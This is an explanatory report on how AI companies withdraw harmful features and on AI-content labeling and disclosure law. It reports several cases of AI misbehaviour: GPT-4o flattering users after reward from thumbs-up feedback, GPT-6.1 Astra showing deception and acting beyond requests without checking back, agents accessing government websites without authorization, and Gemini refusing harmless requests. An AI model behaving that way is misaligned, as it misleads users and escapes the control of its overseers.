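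None of these responses works once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The company can delete its download page or publish a safer version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of such a model for more safety work. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published the model that August.

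### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's May 2 postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

The cause was probably in the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main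 signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

The finished update then went through four kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
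- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- In spot checks, known inside the company as "vibe checks", experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. The expert testers hadn't been told to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Managers had to weigh a few people's unease against good results from users in the A/B test, and they chose to launch because of those results, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

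Measuring what made the testers uneasy might have helped. Someone could have written 200 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, given them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each one agreed. That would have taken a few days at most, and if the testers' hunch was wrong, it would have kept that hunch from delaying the launch. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because if flattery makes people press thumbs-up, ten times as many users would only have produced a more precise version of the same misleading result.

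OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable while moving everyone to the earlier version. The flattering model was live for about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

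Afterward OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because staff had expected a subtle change, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

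In its postmortem, the company was unusually frank about who knew what before the launch. But it didn't say roughly how many conversations went wrong or whether anyone was harmed, and outsiders can't check how many testers objected or how strongly.

### Meta's three days with Instagram tagging

Meta announced Muse Image at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2026. One function, which was on by default, let people generate pictures of someone by tagging that person's public Instagram account. At 3:45 p.m. on July 10, less than 77 hours later, Meta added a paragraph to the announcement saying that the function was no longer available.

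Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that a user could tag any adult's public account and that the person tagged got no notification. Anyone who objected had to find the setting and opt out. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* notes that a user needed only a username.

Meta told Axios that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Critics, however, objected to the use of people's faces without permission, and a filter for sexual content would not block an inoffensive picture of a woman at a party she never attended. The talent agency CAA wanted clear, documented consent. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. On July 9 the union said that anything short of a conspicuous opt-in was unacceptable, according to The Straits Times'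 *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Shortly before the withdrawal, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was being "thoughtful" about its next steps.

The problem was the function's default setting, not a malfunction, so a patch would have helped little. Meta could either make the function opt-in or remove it. It removed the function and kept Muse Image. Meta's updated *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) still describes plans to bring the generator to Facebook, Messenger, more countries and advertisers.

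This was probably the right measure for the complaint about tagging, but it left two problems. Clara Fulks, a content creator who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow that a feature letting users "remix" other people's content was still on by default. She also said that Meta hadn't removed pictures made while tagging was available (Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*). Meta didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), a July 8 entry in its database of AI incidents, had already noted that opting out didn't remove existing images. Switching off a generator doesn't remove them either, so a withdrawal plan also needs a decision about what the tool has already made.

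Meta's explanation was much less detailed than OpenAI's. Meta said it had meant to provide a useful tool and give people control, but that according to feedback the feature had "missed the mark". It didn't explain who chose the default or what any review before launch had found. PPC Land's *meta drops instagram tagging tool preps muse image for advertisers* notes that Meta also didn't disclose how many images people had made or how many accounts they had tagged.

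### Five withdrawals compared

Three earlier cases show how much the scope and length of a withdrawal can vary.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people without accounting for requests where that made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

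Apple's iPhone software summarized notifications from news apps, and in December 2024 one summary contained the false claim, attributed to the BBC, that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update on January 16, 2025. The suspension reached most users with the public update later that month.

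In October 2025, people used OpenAI's Sora app to make insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request. The company acknowledged a strong free-speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness.

| Case | Trigger | Time to action | Measure | Explanation | Return |
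|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering replies | 4 days after rollout began | Rollback | Too much weight on short-term feedback | OpenAI kept the earlier version while it tested fixes |
| Muse Image tagging, 2026 | Use of public photos by default | 3 days after launch | Function removed, generator kept | It "missed the mark" | None announced |
| Gemini images of people, 2024 | Historically wrong pictures | 3 weeks after launch, but within days of the outcry | Pause on all images of people | Poor tuning and excessive caution | After 6 months, for paying users first |
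| Apple news summaries, 2025 | False headlines | 34 days after the BBC's complaint | Pause for news and entertainment apps | Summaries needed improvement | After 8 months, with a warning |
| King's likeness in Sora, 2025 | Disrespectful videos | 16 days after launch | Block on one person | Families should have control | None announced |

The times start from different events, so they don't show which company was quickest. Some of the difference is also technical, because Apple's summaries ran on people's phones, while the tools in the other four cases ran on servers.

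How much a company withdraws depends on where the fault is. Google's tuning affected pictures of people in general, and Google couldn't have listed every historical scene that might go wrong. OpenAI could block King by name with very little effect on other users, though a teacher who wanted a respectful video of him could no longer make one. Other families still had to make their own requests.

Google and Apple took far longer to restore their features than to suspend them. A company can switch off a feature in minutes, but it has to find the cause of the problem, fix it and test the result before switching the feature back on. Managers should therefore plan for a pause of half a year, even if they expect it to last a week.

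### Patch it or switch it off?

Suppose the photo editor is live and producing 500 harmful pictures a day. A full fix will take five days. A patch will be ready after one day and will stop 80% of the harmful pictures, leaving 100 a day for the four days until the full fix.

| Choice | Harmful pictures in five days | Lawful use lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it live until the full fix | 2,500 | None |
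| Leave it live and patch it after one day | 500 + (4 × 100) = 900 | Only what the patch wrongly blocks |
| Switch it off for one day, then reopen with the patch | 4 × 100 = 400 | One day |
| Switch it off until the full fix | 0 | Five days |

A simple rule is to keep the editor off for as long as the harm it would do in a day outweighs the value of a day's lawful use. If people make a million lawful edits a day, switching it off on the first day prevents 500 harmful pictures and blocks a million lawful edits, or 2,000 for each harmful picture prevented. Once the patch is ready, each further day off prevents only 100 harmful pictures and blocks 10,000 lawful edits for each one.

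The team then has to judge how bad one harmful picture is, measured by how many lawful edits it would give up to prevent it. If the number is below 2,000, as it might be for a birthday card with the wrong year, the editor should stay live while engineers prepare the patch. If it is between 2,000 and 10,000, the team should switch the editor off for a day and reopen it with the patch. If it is above 10,000, the editor should stay off until the full fix is ready. Most people would probably put a fake nude of a classmate in this last group, because preventing it would only make 10,000 people wait a few days for edits such as adding party hats to their photos.

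The rule also works poorly for severe harms because it treats harm and convenience as if the same people experienced both. A woman shown in a fake nude gets nothing from other people's holiday pictures. For sexual images of real people, a fixed rule is better. The company should switch the editor off at the first confirmed case that staff can reproduce, and leave the counting until afterward.

The first figures will also be wrong. If the figure of 500 comes from user reports and only one victim in ten reports a picture, the true figure is 5,000 a day. Switching the editor off would then block only 200 lawful edits for each harmful picture prevented on the first day, and 1,000 on later days, so it would make sense to do so for much milder harms. The patch may also stop only 20% of harmful pictures instead of 80%. At 500 a day before the patch, that would leave 2,100 harmful pictures over five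 days, hardly better than doing nothing.

This uncertainty is a reason to switch a feature off early when the harm is serious. Most people can make their edits a day later if the alarm turns out to be false, but nobody can recall harmful pictures that got out while the team waited. The argument is weaker for a tool that people depend on, such as one that describes images to blind users, because an outage harms them immediately.

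Some abusers would also move to another generator, so withdrawing the feature may prevent fewer than 500 harmful pictures a day. Withdrawal still has some effect, because using a separate tool takes more steps than using a built-in generator.

The real cases were often easier than this one because the company could stop the harm without stopping everything else. OpenAI kept almost all of ChatGPT's usefulness by going back to the earlier version of GPT-4o. Meta's users lost only one way to choose a photo. A team that stores earlier versions and can turn off each function separately will face fewer hard choices.

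### The cost to users

People can become attached to a feature, as OpenAI learned from the same model a few months after the rollback. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and users protested immediately. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said it was like losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1% of users were using the model daily, which was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

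This was a product replacement rather than a response to an incident, but a similar reaction would complicate any withdrawal. Protest is poor evidence that a company was wrong to remove something, because dependence on a chatbot may be one of the harms the company is trying to reduce. Nor does protest show that the users are wrong. Someone who talks to a particular model every night can be distressed when it is removed for any reason, and a sudden withdrawal could be risky for a person already in crisis.

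A company that retires a feature on its own schedule can give users weeks of notice and a way to save their work. In an emergency it can do neither, but it can still tell users what has happened, keep their saved material available and direct them to a safer version. Businesses that built products on the feature need the same information, or they may spend the first day looking for a fault in their own software.

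Frequent withdrawals could also make employees reluctant to raise concerns. If every report shuts down a colleague's product for a week, some employees will wait to report a problem until they are certain of it. Smaller measures, such as a patch or a limit on one function, make early reports less disruptive.

### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra before launch

A model is easiest to withdraw before anyone has it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version gave up less easily on a task, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to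 go beyond the original request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The model's strengths and faults were closely related. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that developers had expected it to be better at working without human help. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful for that kind of work, but also more likely to do something nobody authorized. A test that counted only finished tasks would have rewarded both the persistence and the unauthorized actions, much as the thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery.

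In April 2025, OpenAI launched a model despite its testers' doubts. It then used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and the results didn't directly block launches. After rolling the model back, OpenAI promised to change that, and 17 months later it held back a model partly because of deception. The decision is consistent with the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the new process caused it or whether the model was bad enough that the old process would have stopped it too.

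Holding the model back also inconvenienced users relatively little. They kept the tools they already had, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. The delay was short as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor and includes a section on deception, came out on November 17, 50 days after the announcement.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the risk inside the company, where staff may still run it. Unlike a photo editor that nobody can use, an agent with access to the company's own systems may do harm even when the public can't reach it. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research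 and internal use as well as public release.

### Does publicity matter more than harm?

Many people suspect that companies withdraw features because of bad headlines rather than measured harm, and much of the record is consistent with this. In all five cases in the table, people complained publicly before the company acted, and no company's main explanation included a count of the people harmed; Meta, for example, referred only to feedback.

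PPC Land reports that a few weeks before the Muse Image launch, a different Meta tool automatically altered an Instagram advertisement for the outdoor retailer REI and deformed the bicycle in it. The advertisement ran for about a week before REI's marketing staff noticed and had it removed. The two cases show how long a fault can last when nobody is looking for it, but they don't prove that publicity explains the different outcomes, because a misshapen bicycle is a trivial harm compared with the use of people's faces.

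But publicity wasn't enough to make X withdraw Grok's image generator, even though Grok attracted more attention than any of these tools and independent groups had estimated that it produced millions of harmful pictures. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it, so the decision didn't depend on a public outcry about it. OpenAI was under general pressure at the time, though, with a White House meeting on AI the next day, so the decision wasn't free of outside influence.

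What a company would lose by withdrawing a feature may explain its decision as much as the headlines do. Meta gave up one way of choosing a photo, and OpenAI gave up videos of one man. X would have given up a feature that coincided with record engagement. Regulators may matter too. Fulks suggested to Straight Arrow that Meta was thinking about India, where the government reportedly planned to examine whether Muse Image complied with rules on deepfakes, which require illegal content to be removed within three hours of notification. The timing fits that explanation, but the union's protest and other events happened the same week, so timing alone doesn't show what prompted Meta's decision.

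Publicity can also be evidence of harm. User complaints are often the first sign that something is wrong, and OpenAI's staff relied on them during the GPT-4o weekend. With Muse Image, the complaints were close to a direct measure of the harm, because the feature used people's faces without their consent and thousands of people were saying they didn't consent.

The larger difficulty is that public cases are a biased sample. Suppose companies withdraw 100 features in a year, 90 of them quietly because of internal measurements and ten after an outcry. If outsiders hear only about the ten, they will conclude that companies act only after an outcry. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been one of the quiet cases if the *Wall Street Journal* hadn't reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it. The bias can also run the other way, because the public record also omits features that did harm, attracted no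 attention and stayed live. Those cases would support the suspicion that companies act only under public pressure.

A fair test of how much publicity matters would need companies' complete incident logs, including incidents that led to no action. Each entry would have to record when staff first measured the harm, when the first news report appeared and when the company decided what to do. If companies acted just as quickly on serious incidents that never reached the press, publicity would matter less than it seems.

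## Do labels tell people which content was made by AI?

Withdrawing a generator doesn't remove the pictures it has already made, and people who see those pictures may not know they are fake. Labels are supposed to tell them, but in the most recent audit, four large platforms had labeled only a third of the realistic fakes that experts found in posts on subjects such as war and politics.

A company that runs a social network with a built-in generator knows which pictures its own tool made. For all other content, it relies on users to disclose honestly that they used AI, or on one of three technical methods.

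### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

The first method is signed metadata, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When ChatGPT makes an image, OpenAI's software attaches a record that names the tool and signs it with a secret key. The signature also covers a fingerprint of the image, so anyone can check whether someone has altered the image or the record. But people can still remove the whole record, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking a screenshot is enough to do so. A valid record is therefore good evidence that AI made an image, but viewers can't conclude that a person made an image just because it has no record.

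An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but matching software can detect, so it can survive a screenshot. The main weakness is that only software built for a particular watermark can find it. Google now shares SynthID with other companies, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That helps, but people can still choose a generator that adds no watermark. A real photo could also test as AI-made if someone trying to discredit it used a watermarking tool to make a trivial edit.

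The third method, a classifier, looks for traces that generators tend to leave, so it needs no mark. But it may not recognize the output of a new generator, and small changes to a picture can cause errors. It can also flag real photos as AI-made. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, 10% of them AI-made, and its classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones. It would correctly label 90,000 pictures and wrongly label 18,000, so one label in six would be false. YouTube, which introduced its own detection system in May 2026, lets creators remove the labels that system applies, but not those based on more reliable signals.

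Text is harder to mark because plain text can't carry metadata. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to start watermarking its chatbot's text under the new EU rules. Text classifiers have the same problems as image classifiers. The Reuters Institute notes that even the Pangram classifier, which does well in independent tests, can fail on new models or on AI text reworked to sound human.

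### One image from ChatGPT to a feed

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, followed generated files through each of these steps in September 2026. One was a realistic picture of a person walking down a street, made with ChatGPT. It had a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark when it was generated, and OpenAI's checking tool recognized it.

The researchers then posted the picture from an empty account and waited 24 hours. Instagram and X labeled it, but TikTok didn't. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, and it labeled pictures from Gemini and Grok that carried such data. So the information was there, and TikTok's software either didn't detect it or didn't act on it.

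When the researchers downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, except those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labeled. If somebody saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another, the watermark may therefore be the only mark left, and a platform that reads only metadata would miss it.

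Labels can also be hard to find in the feed. In a larger sample, 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were visible on the post itself. Users had to open the description to see the rest, which few are likely to do while scrolling.

### Who must do what under EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work between the companies that offer generators and the people who use them.

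| Who | Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a generator | Mark all output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Business or professional using one | Visibly disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | August 2, 2026 |
| Private person using one | None | – |
| Platform that only hosts the result | None | – |

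The marking duty exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A large company that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. Older systems had four extra months to comply, which ended only three days ago, so no audit has yet examined the duty in full effect.

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a newspaper or advertising agency has to disclose its deepfakes, with lighter rules for satire and art. A private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media doesn't have to disclose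 it, unless the activity is professional, which includes regularly earning money from it.

The company behind the photo editor must mark every substantial edit, but a user who puts a colleague in an embarrassing scene for fun doesn't have to tell anyone that it is fake. This exemption covers many of the people who post fakes, so viewers depend on the platform to tell them which images are fake. The exemption is still understandable, because few people would want regulators checking family photos.

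The AI Act places no obligations on platforms that only host such pictures, although the European Commission's guidelines strongly encourage them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act goes further for the largest platforms by listing prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures they can use to reduce systemic risks, and official guidance on elections recommends such labels. A platform could still argue that other measures work equally well. EU law is therefore strictest about generators, although the ChatGPT picture lost its provenance information on the platforms.

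### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the final code on marking and labeling on June 10, 2026. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 50. Those that don't sign must convince regulators that their own methods are good enough.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) holds that no single method is reliable enough. Providers that sign the code must generally add both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no marking. Providers must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. Classifiers are optional because the drafters did not consider them "mature enough" to meet the law's requirements.

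The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organizations that had signed by November 18. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 103 that had signed the section for providers. Neither xAI nor TikTok was on the list. Platforms that sign are only "encouraged" to keep metadata on the posts they carry.

Signing doesn't guarantee a working tool either. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with popular generators, including some that hadn't signed. Seven didn't appear to have one, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator. Some of these companies may have released or improved detectors since.

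### China, India and California

Three other places also put duties on platforms, although California's don't apply yet.

| Place | In force | Companies that offer generators | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 1, 2025 | Add visible labels and metadata | Check uploads for marks and label what they find |
| India | February 20, 2026 | Add visible labels and embedded identifiers | If large, ask users to declare AI-made posts and verify the answers |
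| California | August 2, 2026 for generators, January 1, 2027 for platforms | Add hidden marks, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector | If large, show users any standard provenance data and don't remove it |

China's rules let platforms label posts with different degrees of certainty. A post is labeled as AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI if it merely shows signs of AI. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable classifier, since wrongly labeling a post as suspected AI does less damage than wrongly labeling it as AI-made. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China also penalizes both removing labels and falsely labeling human work.

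California's law covers generators with at least a million monthly users. Its platform rules, which start in less than a month, address the stage where the ChatGPT picture lost its metadata. They won't help if someone removes the metadata before uploading.

### Do platforms label what they receive?

The simplest audit is to post AI-made files and count how many get labeled. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes doing this with a single Sora video. All eight platforms removed its C2PA record, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open. Three larger tests followed.

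| Audit | Posts | Labeled | Results by platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 8 | 1 (13%) | Only YouTube |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 169 (33%) | Pinterest best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files | No overall figure | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | 36 (61%) | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

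Labeling has probably improved, but by less than the table shows. Indicator used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used one or two files from each of ten tools. Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% may be partly due to this difference in files. The improvement hasn't been steady either. In March, YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the news standards body IPTC, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

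In its first audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. In March, whether content was labeled also depended on the device used to upload it. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could read, so most of the missing labels weren't due to missing information.

These tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise, and real posts are harder to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August, using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and a few about AI. Three researchers examined a random 500 for signs of AI and applied the EU's definition of a deepfake. They found 43 deepfakes among the posts from the non-AI searches, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share of deepfakes with a label could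 be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views, counting only those with view counts available.

The researchers could count only the fakes they recognized. Five posts they had judged real or unclear turned out to have an AI label, so the platform sometimes had information that the researchers lacked.

Users apply many of the labels themselves, including about 40% of those on Instagram and TikTok. But X doesn't require users to label AI-made content, and Instagram requires it for realistic video and audio but not for still images. Creators also have a reason not to label their posts, because some studies have found that people engage less with posts labeled as AI-made.

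### What labels do to viewers

Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 12 Instagram-style posts to each of 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Six posts had real news photos and six had AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". All participants then judged whether the events shown had happened.

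Labels reduced belief in the AI pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect that would move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to roughly the 39th. Belief in the pictures without labels rose by about 0.05 standard deviations. People seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that a picture was real.

That is useful when the unlabeled picture is real and harmful when it is a fake that the platform missed. A rough calculation shows how much the missed ones matter. If a platform labels a share c of all fakes, the average change in belief across all of them is

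−0.27c + 0.05(1 − c)

At the one-third coverage found in the 2026 audit, this comes to about −0.06, less than a quarter of the effect of labeling every fake. Below about 16% coverage, labels would make people believe fakes more on average. The calculation assumes that the side effect is the same for fakes and real photos and doesn't change with coverage, which the experiment didn't test. Still, it suggests that partial labeling helps somewhat, though much less than the number of labels implies.

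*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger study of 11,044 people across two experiments, also found that labels made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true. Readers may take an AI label, which describes how a picture was made, as a judgment on whether the story is true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people true and false claims, some with AI-made images and some with real photos. Labels reduced belief in claims with AI-made images, whether the claims were true or false, and increased belief in false claims with real photos. The increase is worrying because an old photo with a false caption is a common form of misinformation, and AI labels don't apply to real photos.

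Labels have less influence on opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. A campaign that posts large numbers of AI-written arguments on a network would therefore lose little persuasive power by labeling them as AI-written.

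Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photo or a matching AI image. Interest in the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-made, even when it was real. Labels did little to correct people's mistakes about whether the image was AI-made.

One remedy is to use separate labels for how a picture was made and whether it is likely to deceive. Meta already has a stronger "High Risk AI" label for some posts. Its Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled that Meta should have applied that label to a post it had left without one, and called for separate rules on AI-made content. Platforms could leave the risk label off harmless AI illustrations, but somebody has to judge each post, which is slower and more open to dispute than reading metadata.

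### Do labels help the victim of a sexual deepfake?

Critics of labeling can point to Grok. Its pictures of undressed women appeared as replies from Grok's own account, so nearly everyone who saw them already knew what a label would have told them, that AI had made the pictures. The women were still humiliated, because the harm came from the use of their bodies without consent and didn't depend on deceiving viewers.

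The criticism is right about the harm, but it doesn't show that labeling laws have failed. The European Commission's guidelines say Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation. They also say that properly marking a picture doesn't make it lawful. Consent rules, removal deadlines and the EU's ban on nudification systems address sexual deepfakes directly.

A platform may wrongly treat a label as a sufficient response. Rijsbosch and colleagues found four sexual deepfakes on X in their sample, all behind an age restriction and still online two to four weeks later. They don't report whether the pictures showed real people. If the pictures did, neither an age restriction nor a label would have been enough.

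Labels and marks can still help some victims. If a woman's employer or family believes a fake picture of her is real, she can use a detector's result to show that it isn't. She shouldn't need that proof to get the picture removed, since the US removal law covers both real and AI-made images. But labelling may leave her worse off if the fake has no mark, because people who are used to seeing labels may be more inclined to think it is real.

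Marks can also help investigators trace a picture. The EU code encourages providers to record the name of the tool, the company and the time of creation, but not private information about the user. The mark can lead police to the company, which may be able to match the picture to an account if it has kept records. Tracing works best with mainstream tools such as the photo editor. The operator of a nudify site has little reason to mark its pictures, and the person who posts one can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot.

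## What must companies disclose about their AI systems, and what do the disclosures show?

The EU and some US states now require companies to disclose some information about how often their image generators make fake nudes or whether their filters work, though often only to regulators. Labels on individual pictures don't provide this information. The EU's rules are much broader than the states', but X's published risk reports in the EU still left out Grok, and companies rarely publish how often a live generator fails.

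### EU duties, by audience

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives each audience something different. These are the main duties of the largest platforms.

| Audience | What the platform must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Its risk assessment, the measures it took, the audit report and its response to the audit | Within three months of receiving the audit report |
| The public | Moderation figures, including error rates for automated tools | Every six months |
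| People whose posts or accounts it restricts | The reasons, whether software was involved, and how to appeal | When the restriction takes effect |
| Regulators | The full risk assessment, plus data and explanations they ask for | On completion or on request |
| Auditors | The data and access they need | Every year |
| Researchers who qualify | Public data and, with a regulator's approval, internal data | After a successful application |

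The company writes the risk assessment itself, then chooses and pays an outside firm to audit whether it has met its duties under the DSA. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company may remove confidential information from the published versions, but regulators get the full text.

The deadline for publishing an assessment is counted from the audit, so the public may not see it until more than a year after the company wrote it. If a generator gets a new version every couple of months, the assessment will by then describe a version that has been replaced.

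National regulators also publish a yearly survey of systemic risks through the European Board for Digital Services. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) describes the first survey, in which the board stressed that these risks come from a platform's design and scale rather than from individual posts.

The moderation reports must include the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, but the reported error rate depends on how the company finds its errors. Suppose the example filter, which blocked 59,400 requests a day, 49,900 of them lawful, removed posts instead. If 2% of the people with wrongly removed posts appealed and all of them won, the company would reverse about 1,000 decisions a day. It could then report an error rate of 1.7%, when the true rate was 84%. A company that checked a random sample of removals would report a figure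 much closer to the true rate, and would look far worse as a result.

The duty to give reasons covers restrictions on material that users provide, such as removing a post or suspending an account. A generator that refuses to make a picture probably isn't restricting anything the user has posted, so the user may have no right to an explanation. Refusals could be missing from the moderation figures for the same reason.

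A person shown in a fake picture needs to know what happened to her complaint. The DSA requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided. But she has to find the picture before she can report it. One route in xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* starts from the link to the chat or image in Grok, which a woman who has seen only a copy in a group chat may not have.

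### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the model underneath the feature. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, meaning ones that can do many different tasks, have had to prepare three kinds of document:

- Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, covering matters such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The office can ask for it, but the public can't.
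- Information for companies that build the model into their own products, including what it can and can't do.
- A public summary of the material used in training.

If the social network bought the photo editor's model from another developer, it would be entitled to the second kind. That would help its testers, who otherwise have to find the model's weaknesses themselves.

Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Widespread fake nudes could arguably qualify if one of these models generated them. But the report goes to the office, so victims and other users might never see it.

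### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The main American laws on reporting AI incidents are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and both deal with catastrophes. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 more closely.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Main developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same |
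| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
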